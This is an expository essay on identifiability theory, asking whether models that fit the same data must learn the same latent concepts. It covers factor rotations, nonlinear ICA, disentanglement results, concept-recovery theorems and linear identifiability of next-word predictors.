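# Are learned concepts essentially unique? Identifiability theorems, feature-finding and the reality of concepts

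## What would it mean for a set of concepts to be unique?

Statistical models and neural networks build an internal description of the data they learn from, and researchers often call the parts of that description the system's concepts. It is an open question how far the data determines these concepts, and so whether two systems that model the same data equally well must divide it into the same ones. Statisticians and econometricians have studied versions of this problem since the mid-twentieth century under the name of identifiability, and machine-learning theorists have since extended that work to neural networks. In AI alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), John Wentworth's work on natural latents and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation both include theorems about when two agents must posit the same concepts.

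In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) start from the suspicion that the division into concepts is arbitrary and work through an example with 36 points on a plane. The points fall into four clusters, and the clusters into two groups. One model generates the points one at a time, each depending on all the points before it. A second uses a neural network to turn one long random vector into all 36 points at once. A third samples a centre for each group, then a centre for each cluster near its group's centre, then a shape that all the clusters share, and scatters the points accordingly. All three can fit the same distribution, but only the third has a part that corresponds to the position of a cluster, and most people would say that it gets the structure of the data right. A theory of uniqueness needs a definition of "right" and the conditions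 under which different modellers would arrive at the same parts.

### Variables, scope and bits

The given variables are the quantities that a model has to account for, such as the words of a sentence. A latent variable is a quantity that the model posits to explain them, such as the sentence's topic. In an example from *Natural Latents* (2025), the given variables are 1000 rolls of a die and the latent variable is the die's unknown bias. Any 999 of the rolls lead to nearly the same estimate of the bias.

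In *Condensation*, an exposition of Eisenstat's theory, Demski (2025) prefers to treat the given variables as questions that somebody wants answered. He advises against equating them with raw observations, because splitting observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. This matters for comparing models, since two models can agree or disagree about how to explain something only if both are given the same variables.

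Latent variables differ in how much of the data they bear on. In the sentence "The dogs in the yard bark at strangers", the plural number of the subject bears on two words, "dogs" and "bark". The topic bears on nearly all the words, while the choice of "yard" over "garden" bears on just one. A latent variable's scope is the set of given variables it is about (Eisenstat's term is "contribution"). In these theories, a concept is a piece of information about the data together with its scope, so two models that attach the information "plural" to different words have different concepts. A representation is the whole description. In a latent variable model, it consists of all the latent variables with their scopes. In a neural network, it is the list of numbers, or activations, that some layer computes from each input.

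Information theory supplies the units for comparing latent variables. The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits it takes to state its value:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since its result is seldom news. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is what remains of Y's entropy for somebody who already knows X. If Y is a second record of the same fair toss, H(Y|X) is 0 bits, and if Y is a separate fair coin, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the amount that the two variables share: 1 bit for two copies of one toss, 0 bits for two separate coins, and 0.53 bits if the copyist gets the result wrong one time in ten.

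Two models contain the same latent variable, called A in one and B in the other, if the conditional entropies H(B|A) and H(A|B) are both zero or close to it. Both conditions are needed because A can determine B, making H(B|A) = 0, without B determining A. For example, the face of a fair die determines whether the number is even, but knowing whether it is even leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of uncertainty about the face. Gillen and Chiang state the uniqueness results for natural latents and for perfectly scoring condensations in this form, as variables that are functions of each other.

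### Unique up to what?

Two models need not agree exactly. One may record heads as 1 and tails as 0 while the other does the reverse, and no number of coin tosses will show that either is wrong. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) describes this freedom in general for models that draw a latent value z from some distribution and apply a function f to it to produce data. For any invertible map A, we can replace every z with A(z), and replace f with a function that first undoes A and then applies f, without changing the data. For example, a model of people's heights can hold its latent variable in centimetres or inches, provided it converts at the end.

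The same paper proves that maps of this kind generate every model equivalent to a given one, so whether a model's parameters are identifiable depends on which maps A the model family allows. Restricting the family to certain distributions and functions f reduces the number of allowed maps. Much of identifiability theory is a search for restrictions that are mild enough to be plausible but strong enough to leave only harmless maps.

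Uniqueness is therefore always uniqueness up to some class of maps. Two representations f and f′ agree up to a class 𝓗 if f = h ∘ f′ for some map h in 𝓗, meaning that applying h to the output of f′ gives f. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, require 𝓗 to be a group, so it contains the inverse of every map in it. Without inverses, f could agree with f′ while f′ did not agree with f. The choice of class matters greatly to an interpreter, someone who inspects the internals of a trained network to work out what it has learned.

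| Agreement up to | What may differ | What an interpreter can still read off |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | The order and the signs of the coordinates | Each coordinate on its own: which inputs move it, and how far |
| Signed permutation and rescaling | Also the unit of each coordinate | Each coordinate on its own, and ratios within it, but no comparison of size between coordinates |
| Rigid motion | A rotation, a reflection, a shift of the origin | Distances between inputs, and so neighbours and clusters, but no single coordinate |
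| Invertible linear map | Also stretching and shearing | Whether a weighted sum of coordinates can recover a property |
| Any invertible function | All of the geometry | Which information is present |

Signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and may flip their signs, don't change which concepts the coordinates represent. As Nelson and colleagues note, it is arbitrary whether an object's horizontal position runs from left to right or from right to left. An interpreter who has found a coordinate for horizontal position in one network will find it in the next too, under a different number and perhaps with its sign reversed. Similarly, relabelling the values of a variable that has only a few, such as topic, doesn't change the concept.

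Rotations pose a more serious problem. Suppose that one network has a coordinate s for how cheerful a text is and a coordinate t for how formal it is, while another stores p = s + t and q = s − t. Apart from an overall change of scale, this is a rigid motion, and no information is lost, because s = (p + q)/2 and t = (p − q)/2. But p is highest for texts that are both cheerful and formal, so a researcher who looks at p alone may well name it "official congratulations", which would describe the axes this network happened to use.

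Linear maps can change even the distances between texts. Place three texts at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1) in the coordinates s and t. The text at (0, 1) is the nearest neighbour of the one at the origin. A network that records formality on a scale ten times larger puts it at (0, 10), so the text at (3, 0) becomes the nearest instead. A claim that a network treats two texts as similar may therefore hold in one run but not in another. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some property, can be carried over by changing its weights. If weights w predict cheerfulness from f, and f = Af′ for an invertible matrix A, then the weights Aᵀw predict it equally well from f′.

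Agreement up to any invertible function seems to be the weakest kind of agreement, and for a whole representation it can be trivial. Any two representations that lose nothing about the data are invertible functions of each other, because one can recover the data from either and then compute the other. Agreement is more informative when it holds part by part, either for a single latent variable in each model or for a latent variable together with those of wider scope. The theories of natural latents and condensation allow any invertible function, so they mainly concern how information is divided into parts and hardly concern how each part stores it.

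Sometimes even a one-to-one pairing of parts is too much to expect. *Research directions in condensation* considers a random walk, whose position goes up or down by a random step at each moment. One model's latent variables are the walk's positions at certain cut points, which divide the walk into shorter and shorter stretches; another model uses different cut points. The variables of the two models do not pair off, though any given variable in one should be nearly determined by a few variables in the other. Whether to count this as the same set of concepts is partly a matter of taste, but the two models have much more in common than two arbitrary models would.

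### Agreement, truth and independence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that separate training runs arrive at the same representation, that a representation matches the factors that generated the data, and that the concepts in it exist whether or not anything models them. According to Nelson and colleagues, most earlier work treated the stability of representations as a single property. They call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and a match with the generating factors structural identifiability.

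A model is statistically identifiable up to 𝓗 if any two parameter settings that achieve the lowest possible expected loss yield representations that differ only by a map in 𝓗. Since exact agreement is unrealistic for large networks, Nelson and colleagues also define a near version, in which the representations may still differ by a distance of at most ε after a map in 𝓗 is applied, on all inputs outside a set of probability zero. Both definitions assume unlimited data and parameters that achieve the lowest possible loss. Actual training has neither, so whether two trained networks agree has to be measured.

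Structural identifiability compares the model's representation with something outside the model, a vector u of unobserved factors that generated the data. For microscope images of cells, u might include each cell's biological state and the quirks of the laboratory that took the picture. The model identifies u up to 𝓗 if, for every best setting of the parameters, some map in 𝓗 takes the resulting representation to within ε of u. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind, showing that, given enough diversity across classes of data, one can recover hidden concepts without assuming their type or the form of the generating process.

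Nelson and colleagues trace the separate histories of the two notions. In textbook statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it give different distributions, a definition that doesn't involve a true value. In 1950, the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl asked instead whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution, which assumes that the model contains the true structure.

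A structural result implies a statistical one. If maps in 𝓗 carry each of two representations to within δ of the same u, then a map in 𝓗 carries one representation to within 2Cδ of the other, where C bounds how far the maps in 𝓗 can stretch distances. General linear maps have no such bound, so the argument is most useful for rigid motions. A statistical result does not imply a structural one. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a linear regression on data from a nonlinear process. Suppose y is x² plus noise, x ranges evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and every analyst fits a straight line by least squares. With enough data they will all report the line y = x − 1/6, even though the process is not linear. Nelson and colleagues add that the analysts have still identified the linear function nearest to the true one. That is fair, but the result depends as much on the decision to fit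 straight lines as on the data. Networks that share an architecture could likewise agree partly because of that architecture.

Structural identifiability in turn assumes that there is a u to recover, so it differs from the claim that u exists independently. In a computer simulation of a biased die, the bias is a number in the program, and one can check whether a model has recovered it. A physical die contains no such number. It has a shape and a distribution of mass, somebody throws it onto a table, and "the bias" summarizes the combined effect of all this for anyone who wants to predict the rolls. Competent statisticians will all posit a bias, and their estimates will converge. It does not obviously follow that the bias would exist if nobody had any interest in predicting dice.

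Theorists differ over how much to claim. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat wants an intersubjective account, which would describe what agents have in common without supposing that one way of doing things is correct. Demski also observes that the mathematics of condensation is less cautious than this, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables, up to isomorphism. That set is correct only relative to the given variables, which somebody chose. Philosophers also dispute what kind of thing a concept is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), and defining a concept as information with a scope does not settle that dispute.

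Agreement between runs matters more immediately to interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network computes by examining its internals. Much of their evidence consists of features, which are directions or components in the activations that seem to represent something, such as a language or a topic. The features they find can depend on the random seed used to train the network, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training data. They can also depend on the seed of the search method, often a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If a feature disappears when a researcher reruns the search on the same network, it is weak evidence about what that network has learned, because the network has not changed. If a feature appears in every search of one network but is missing from a network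 trained with another seed, it may still be real in the first network, and that network's behaviour may depend on it. However, the data did not require it, and findings about it may not apply to other models.

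## Why does fitting the data not settle which concepts a model uses?

Two models can fit the same data perfectly and still explain it with different latent variables. The oldest example comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Its model is

x = Wz + noise,

where x is the list of measurements, z is the list of factors, and the matrix W sets how strongly each factor affects each measurement. The factors are independent of one another, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

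### Turning the axes

Suppose that x holds a pupil's scores on four tests. One analyst explains the vocabulary and reading scores by verbal ability, z₁, and the arithmetic and algebra scores by numerical ability, z₂. Each verbal score is 2z₁ plus noise, and each numerical score is 2z₂ plus noise. Another analyst turns the axes by 45 degrees and uses the factors

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

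Each new factor mixes the old ones in equal parts and is still Gaussian, with variance ½ + ½ = 1. The new factors are jointly Gaussian and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent. They therefore meet every condition that the old ones met. In the new model, a verbal score is √2 z₁′ − √2 z₂′ plus noise, and a numerical score is √2 z₁′ + √2 z₂′ plus noise. The covariance between the two verbal tests is 2 × 2 = 4 in the old model and 2 + 2 = 4 in the new one. Between a verbal and a numerical test, it is 0 in the old model and 2 − 2 = 0 in the new one. The two models predict the same distribution of scores.

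The second analyst would probably call z₁′ "general ability", since it raises all four scores, and z₂′ something like "a leaning towards numbers". Each of these factors affects all four tests, whereas verbal and numerical ability each affect two. The analysts have different concepts, but both sets fit any pupil's results equally well.

The same thing happens for every rotation R. Replacing W by WR and z by Rᵀz leaves the data unchanged, because (WR)(Rᵀz) = Wz. It also leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged, because the density of a standard Gaussian vector is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotations preserve that distance. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. Suppose there is no noise and there are n measurements and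 n factors. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fixed by its n(n + 1)/2 covariances, but W has n² entries. For n = 2, that gives three equations for four unknowns, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined. More data would only make the estimates of the three covariances more precise.

Statisticians have long used procedures such as varimax to choose the rotation that makes W look simplest. In the example, varimax would favour verbal and numerical ability, because half the entries of W are then zero. That may well be a sensible choice, but it comes from a preference for simple matrices, not from the scores.

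### Nonlinear models

The problem gets much worse when a neural network replaces the matrix W with a flexible function f. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the function that mixes the factors is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to explain the data by independent factors, and they differ by more than trivial changes.

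People's heights and weights can illustrate the idea behind their construction. The two are correlated, but we can describe each person by height and by the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. We could equally well use weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. Both descriptions have two independent factors and allow a perfect reconstruction of height and weight, so independence alone gives no reason to prefer either.

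Two decades later, the same difficulty arose in work on disentanglement, the attempt to train networks whose coordinates each follow one of the factors that generated the data, such as an object's colour or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that doing this without labels, as many researchers had hoped to, is impossible in general. If a latent vector has two or more independent coordinates, each with a probability density, then infinitely many invertible maps leave the vector's distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

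The rotation example shows how to build such maps even when the factors are not Gaussian. If colour and size are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can replace each value with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. An object with colour 0.50 and size 0.84 becomes roughly (0, 1), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The two new coordinates are again independent and evenly spread, but each now depends on both colour and size. A network that reverses these steps before drawing the object will produce the same images as the original, so the images alone cannot determine which pair of coordinates generated them.

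Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs). These networks compress each input into a short latent vector and rebuild the input from it, while a penalty keeps the latent vectors close to a chosen distribution. The experiments covered six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images with known generating factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed.

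Neither reconstruction error, which measures how well a model fits the images, nor other scores that need no labels showed a clear pattern that would have let a researcher pick out the well-disentangled runs. Choosing good settings in advance did not help much either. Settings that had scored best in one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data and the same measure. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree about which representations are disentangled.

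Locatello and colleagues trained small networks on data they describe as toy-like, so the percentages are weak evidence about present-day models. The theorem applies to networks of any size, but it depends on the generating process being arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues point out that real processes may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit.

### Assumptions that exclude the rotated solution

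Theorists have since looked for assumptions that the original factors satisfy and their mixtures violate. The oldest is that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees as before. If the flips agree, z₁′ is √2 or −√2 and z₂′ is 0. If they differ, z₁′ is 0 and z₂′ is √2 or −√2. The new factors are uncorrelated, but one is 0 exactly when the other is not, so they are not independent and the assumption rules them out.

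This is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), which engineers use to separate mixed signals. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and it became well known after a 1994 paper by Comon. If the mixing is linear, invertible and free of noise, and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, then the data determine the sources up to their order, signs and units. The method depends on linear mixing because a nonlinear model can turn non-Gaussian factors into Gaussian ones, rotate them and turn them back, as in the colour and size example.

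For nonlinear mixing, most results rely on comparing data from different conditions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each data point comes with an additional observation u, such as a class label or recording time. The factors must be independent of one another given u, and their distributions must change with u. The function from factors to data can be any function that gives different outputs for different settings of the factors, and the result also allows for added noise.

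For example, let z₁ be the brightness of a photograph, z₂ the size of the object in it, and u whether it was taken indoors or outdoors. Suppose both factors have variance 1, except that brightness has variance 4 outdoors. The covariance of the rotated factors is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2, which is 0 indoors but (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 outdoors. The rotated factors are therefore not independent given u, which rules out the rotated model.

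Two labels are enough to rule out this rotation, but ruling out every nonlinear alternative takes more. If the n factors are Gaussian and both their means and their variances change, the theorem requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of u. It then recovers each factor up to order and an invertible function of that factor alone. If only the means change, the rotated factors' means also change, but the rotated factors are still independent with variance 1 under every label, so the data can't rule out the rotated model. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore recover the factors only up to an invertible linear map in that case.

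*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises the requirement that the factors be independent given the label u, because it rules out factors that depend on each other in ways u does not explain. For example, if u is a person's age, height and weight cannot both be factors, because they are correlated among people of the same age.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, drop that requirement and try to recover only some of the latent structure. They define a basic concept as a direction a in the latent space. The concept's value for an input is ⟨a, z⟩, the sum of the input's latent coordinates z weighted by a. Their data consist of one unfiltered collection and several that were filtered, imperfectly, to keep inputs where certain concepts have certain values.

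The case of a single concept shows how filtering can reveal a direction. Suppose that one collection of images favours a redness of about 0.7 and another a redness of about 0.3, with Gaussian error of variance σ² in the filtering. For an image of redness r, the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two collections is

(0.7 − 0.3) r/σ² + a constant.

The ratio is a fact about the images, so every model that fits both collections must reproduce it. The ratio determines r except for its unit and zero point, however complicated the function that produces the pixels. A mixture of redness and size would give the wrong ratio for some images.

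For n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 2 collections, one unfiltered and the rest filtered. No concept's direction may be a weighted sum of the others, the filtered values must be sufficiently varied, and for every pair of concepts some collection must be filtered for the first but not the second. The concepts' values can then be recovered up to their order, units and zero points. The theorem does not cover latent directions outside the span of the concepts' directions, so far fewer collections are needed. Five concepts in a latent space of 1000 dimensions require about seven, whereas recovering the whole space would typically take about a thousand. In tests on synthetic data, with two to four concepts in up to eight latent dimensions, the average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

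The classes in ordinary data sets can sometimes replace deliberate filtering. Zheng and colleagues start from pairs of classes. Images of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and images of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Their first theorem separates the concepts found only in one class from those found in the other, so "shell" cannot be mixed with "predator". The theorem requires the fitted model to have no more links between classes and concepts than the true process has. "Predator" needs one link, to sharks, and "shell" needs one, to turtles. Their two 45-degree mixtures would each vary with both classes, so they would need four links in all. This limit on links is a preference for sparsity, which also motivates sparse autoencoders.

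With only these two classes, "predator" and "sleek body" could still be mixed. To recover every concept that depends on class, Zheng and colleagues require a condition they call structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a set of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and every other concept appears in at least one of the remaining classes. Each concept is then recovered up to order and an invertible function of that concept alone. If the condition holds for only some concepts, the pairwise theorem still applies.

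### Two results from 2026

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, found a quantity that many of these arguments have in common. For each condition a, compare the density of the latent concepts c under a with their density under a fixed reference condition a₀:

Δ(c) = log p(c|a) − log p(c|a₀).

If two models agree about the data under every observed condition, some invertible map must carry the concepts of one to the concepts of the other and preserve Δ for every such condition. Whether the concepts are unique depends on how many maps can do that.

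In the photograph example, Δ is (3/8)z₁² plus a constant when the variance of brightness goes from 1 to 4. In the rotated factors, z₁² is (z₁′ − z₂′)²/2, which contains the product z₁′z₂′. A model whose factors are independent under each condition can't have such a product in Δ, because its log density is a sum of terms that each involve only one factor. If only the means change, Δ is a weighted sum of the factors, and a rotation turns it into another weighted sum, so the rotated model is not ruled out.

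Yi and colleagues also show what the data still determine when there are too few observed conditions, for models in which Δ is always such a weighted sum. If the weights vary in enough directions to span the latent space, the concepts are unique up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If they span only two of three dimensions, the concepts in those two are still unique up to such a map and shift, but the third dimension can be distorted in almost any way.

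Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, bound the ambiguity that remains when the distribution of the factors is unrestricted. They study models of answers to p yes-or-no questions, such as those on an exam, in which the probability of each answer depends on a weighted sum of hidden factors. Exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the weights, because a change in the distribution of the factors can compensate for any small enough change in the weights. But under certain regularity conditions, as p grows, the range of weights that fit equally well shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c(log p)²) for some positive constant c. This is faster than any power of 1/p, so the ambiguity is negligible for a long enough exam.

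The result is encouraging for anyone who worries that exact theorems fail once their assumptions are relaxed. However, Cui and Xu's measure of ambiguity ignores rotations. A very long exam would fix how similar any two questions are in the traits they test, but it would not determine whether those traits are verbal and numerical ability or general ability and a leaning towards numbers.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

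The usual objection to these theorems is that they make assumptions about variables nobody observes. Cui and Xu themselves say that the restrictions in earlier work can be "difficult to verify in practice".

One reply is that the assumptions are mild. Khemakhem and colleagues note that almost any further observation can serve as u, and that the family of distributions they allow for each factor can approximate any distribution. The second point is correct but doesn't answer the complaint about dependence, because approximating each factor separately cannot create a correlation between two of them. Zheng and colleagues argue that factors are often independent once the class is known. For example, "wings" and "feathers" are independent given "bird". They also argue that the classes, such as the animals in a zoo, almost certainly don't all have the same distribution, which is one of their conditions.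 This seems right, and one can check from the images that classes differ.

Structural diversity is more doubtful. Zheng and colleagues concede that it fails if all dog breeds are defined by overlapping features such as barking and being furry. As a partial remedy, they prove that the pattern of links between classes and concepts can be recovered without structural diversity. A researcher could recover the pattern first and then see which concepts meet the condition. But the proof relies on their other assumptions, including independence given the class.

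Rajendran and colleagues suggest that large language models essentially satisfy the theorem's conditions because they learn from such diverse text. They did not test this directly, but they used their framework to adjust the activations of a language model with 7 billion parameters. This raised its accuracy on a test of truthful answering from 25.7% to 29.5%, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 28.8%. This small improvement would be possible even if the training text lacked the diversity that the theorem requires.

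The objection is strongest against structural identifiability, the claim that a model has recovered the factors that generated the data. A good fit cannot establish the assumptions behind this claim, such as the assumption that the factors are independent given u. If no model with such factors fits the data, the assumption is false. But if one does fit, correlated factors might still have generated the same data.

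Showing that two models agree requires much weaker assumptions, because the assumptions only have to hold of the models. Suppose two researchers both use the model of Khemakhem and colleagues, and both match the distribution of the data under every value of u. If the fitted factors vary enough with u, which the researchers can check in their own models, the theorem implies that their factors correspond, whether or not the world contains any such factors. But most trained networks don't belong to these families of models, because nothing in their design makes their activations independent given a label. Networks that predict the next word do share a different restriction on how they turn activations into probabilities, and it leads to a uniqueness theorem that doesn't assume any true factors.

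## What must two networks that predict the same next words have in common?

A language model predicts the next word in two steps. Its layers turn the preceding text x into a list of d numbers, f(x), which are the activations of the last layer. The model also stores an output vector g(y), again of d numbers, for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability of a word depends on how the two line up:

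p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the dot product multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form make the same predictions, then under one further condition their last-layer activations agree up to an invertible linear map. The language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form, and so do ordinary image classifiers, where y is a class label.

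### From equal predictions to a linear map

The proof compares each word with a fixed reference word y₀. In the ratio of their probabilities the long sum cancels, which leaves

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now suppose that a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same d, gives every word the same probability after every text. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so

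(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

Each word supplies one such equation. Choose d words, and let their difference vectors be the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. The d equations together read Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A contains only output vectors, so it is the same for every text.

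For example, suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary is "tea", "coffee" and "water". After "Would you like a cup of", both models give these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Relative to "water", the log-ratios are log 6 = 1.79 for "tea" and log 3 = 1.10 for "coffee". In one model, the difference vectors are (1, 0) for "tea" and (0, 1) for "coffee", so f(x) has to be (1.79, 1.10). In the other, they are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so f′(x) has to be (1.24, 0.55). The numbers depend on the text, but whatever the text, the first coordinate of f is the sum of the two coordinates of f′, and the second is twice the second coordinate of f′.

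The theorem needs no assumptions about how the data arose, because the model must compute its predictions from weighted sums of the entries of f(x). If a network transformed its last layer nonlinearly, no choice of output vectors would restore the old log-ratios. The activations can still be rotated, as in factor analysis, because rotating the output vectors with them leaves the predictions unchanged.

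The simple proof also shows how limited the result is. Up to a linear map, f(x) is a list of d log-ratios between the probabilities of possible next words. Two models with the same predictions agree on that list by definition, and the theorem adds that the last layer contains no other information.

### Does a language model use all its dimensions?

Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. This means there must be d + 1 words whose output vectors do not all fit into a flat space of fewer than d dimensions, so that the model uses all d dimensions to tell words apart. A vocabulary of K words has only K − 1 differences from the reference word, so K must be at least d + 1. A classifier with ten classes and 512 activations in its last layer fails this condition, because its nine difference vectors cannot span 512 dimensions.

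Language models pass it easily. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and at most a few thousand dimensions. The count alone is not enough, since 50,000 vectors can still lie in one plane. But Roeder and colleagues argue that a network's output vectors start from random values, and that randomly chosen vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero.

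This argument is convincing about exact dependence, but near-dependence matters too. Suppose the output vectors of all words differ by at most 0.001 along some direction. The activations can then move by 10 units in that direction while no log-ratio changes by more than 0.01. The theorem still holds for models with exactly equal predictions, but a tiny difference in predictions would allow a large difference in activations. How well a model satisfies the condition is therefore a matter of degree. A researcher could measure that degree from a trained model's output vectors, but could not determine it from the count or the argument from random starting values.

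### Which properties do all equivalent models share?

If the condition holds, linear probes on the last layer carry over from one model to the other, and so does steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Adding v to f′(x) changes the predictions exactly as adding Av to f(x) does. Multiplying by A also keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.

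Two networks that make the same predictions can differ in their individual neurons, as the tea and coffee example shows, and also in the lengths of their vectors and the angles between them. The vectors for "tea" and "coffee" are at right angles in one model and at 45 degrees in the other. Researchers often use the angle between two words' vectors to measure how similar the words are within a model. By that measure, "tea" and "coffee" are unrelated in one model and fairly similar in the other, although the two models make identical predictions.

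*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. For example, if a three-dimensional model's output vectors all have the same third coordinate, the third activation has no effect on any ratio of probabilities, so the network could store the text's length or random numbers there. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map, with a matching map for the output vectors, connects the parts of their activations that affect the predictions. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

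A model's "effective complexity" is the number of dimensions in the part that affects its predictions. It equals the rank of the table that lists the log-ratio of every word after every text, so it depends only on the predictions. A model that uses all of its 1,600 dimensions therefore cannot make exactly the same predictions as a model with 768.

They then ask which linear patterns must appear in every equivalent model. A well-known one is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel, within the part of the space that matters, exactly when

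log [p(easy|x) / p(easiest|x)] = β log [p(lucky|x) / p(luckiest|x)]

for some fixed number β and every text x. This equation mentions only probabilities, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every model with the same predictions. It could equally well hold for four meaningless strings of letters.

A similar result covers linear probes. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text s. In some models, the activations after the question are a linear function of the activations f(s) after s alone, plus a constant, at least in the directions that separate "yes" from "no". A weighted sum of f(s) then gives the log-odds that the model will answer "yes", so a linear probe can predict the answer before the model reads the question. Marconato and colleagues prove that either all equivalent models have this property or none do, provided that the property involves only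 directions that affect predictions, which the diversity condition guarantees.

Under that condition, f(s) is a list of log-ratios, so the probe is a weighted sum of the log-ratios of words that might come directly after s. A probe for English could work by comparing the probability of "the" with those of "le" and "der". Every equivalent model will share this regularity in its predictions, but the finding is narrower than "the model represents the language of the text" suggests.

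The theorem explains why a linear pattern found in one model would reappear in others, but not why such patterns exist at all, which Marconato and colleagues leave open. They also note that researchers often find parallel vectors by plotting the directions in which a model's vectors vary most, even though large distortions in the unused directions would spoil such plots without affecting any prediction. Either these models satisfy the diversity condition, or something in their architecture or training keeps the distortions small.

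### Nearly equal predictions

No two trained networks make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues observe that models of this form cannot even match the true distribution of text exactly, because the exponential gives every string a positive probability and some strings never occur. A theorem about exact equality is therefore useful in practice only if networks with nearly equal predictions have representations related by a nearly linear map.

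Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make almost the same predictions even though their activations are far from being linear maps of each other. They measure the difference between the models' predictions, p and p′, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)] over texts x and words y, with the words drawn from p. The standard training loss is the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant. For any positive threshold, however small, there are two such models whose divergence is below it.

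For example, suppose one classifier looks at a photograph of a truck and gives "truck" a probability of 0.9990, "car" 0.0009 and "frog" 0.0001, while another swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence is only (0.0009 − 0.0001) × log 9, or about 0.0018. But the ratio of "car" to "frog" is 9 to 1 in the first classifier and 1 to 9 in the second. The linear map in the theorem depends on all the log-ratios equally, while the divergence gives hardly any weight to those between improbable labels.

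Their counterexample applies such swaps systematically. Each label has an output vector of length ρ, and the activations for an input point closer to the correct label's vector than to any other label's. The second model swaps the positions of the labels and moves each cluster of inputs with its label. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident in the correct label without moving any activations. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that are linear maps of each other, never rose above 0.001.

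If each input has only one correct label, two classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have unrelated representations. In text, however, several words could often come next, and a good model has to get the ratios between their probabilities right. Nielsen and colleagues reply that in many contexts only a few words are plausible. The ratios among the tens of thousands of other words then hardly affect the loss, though each of those words will be plausible in some other context.

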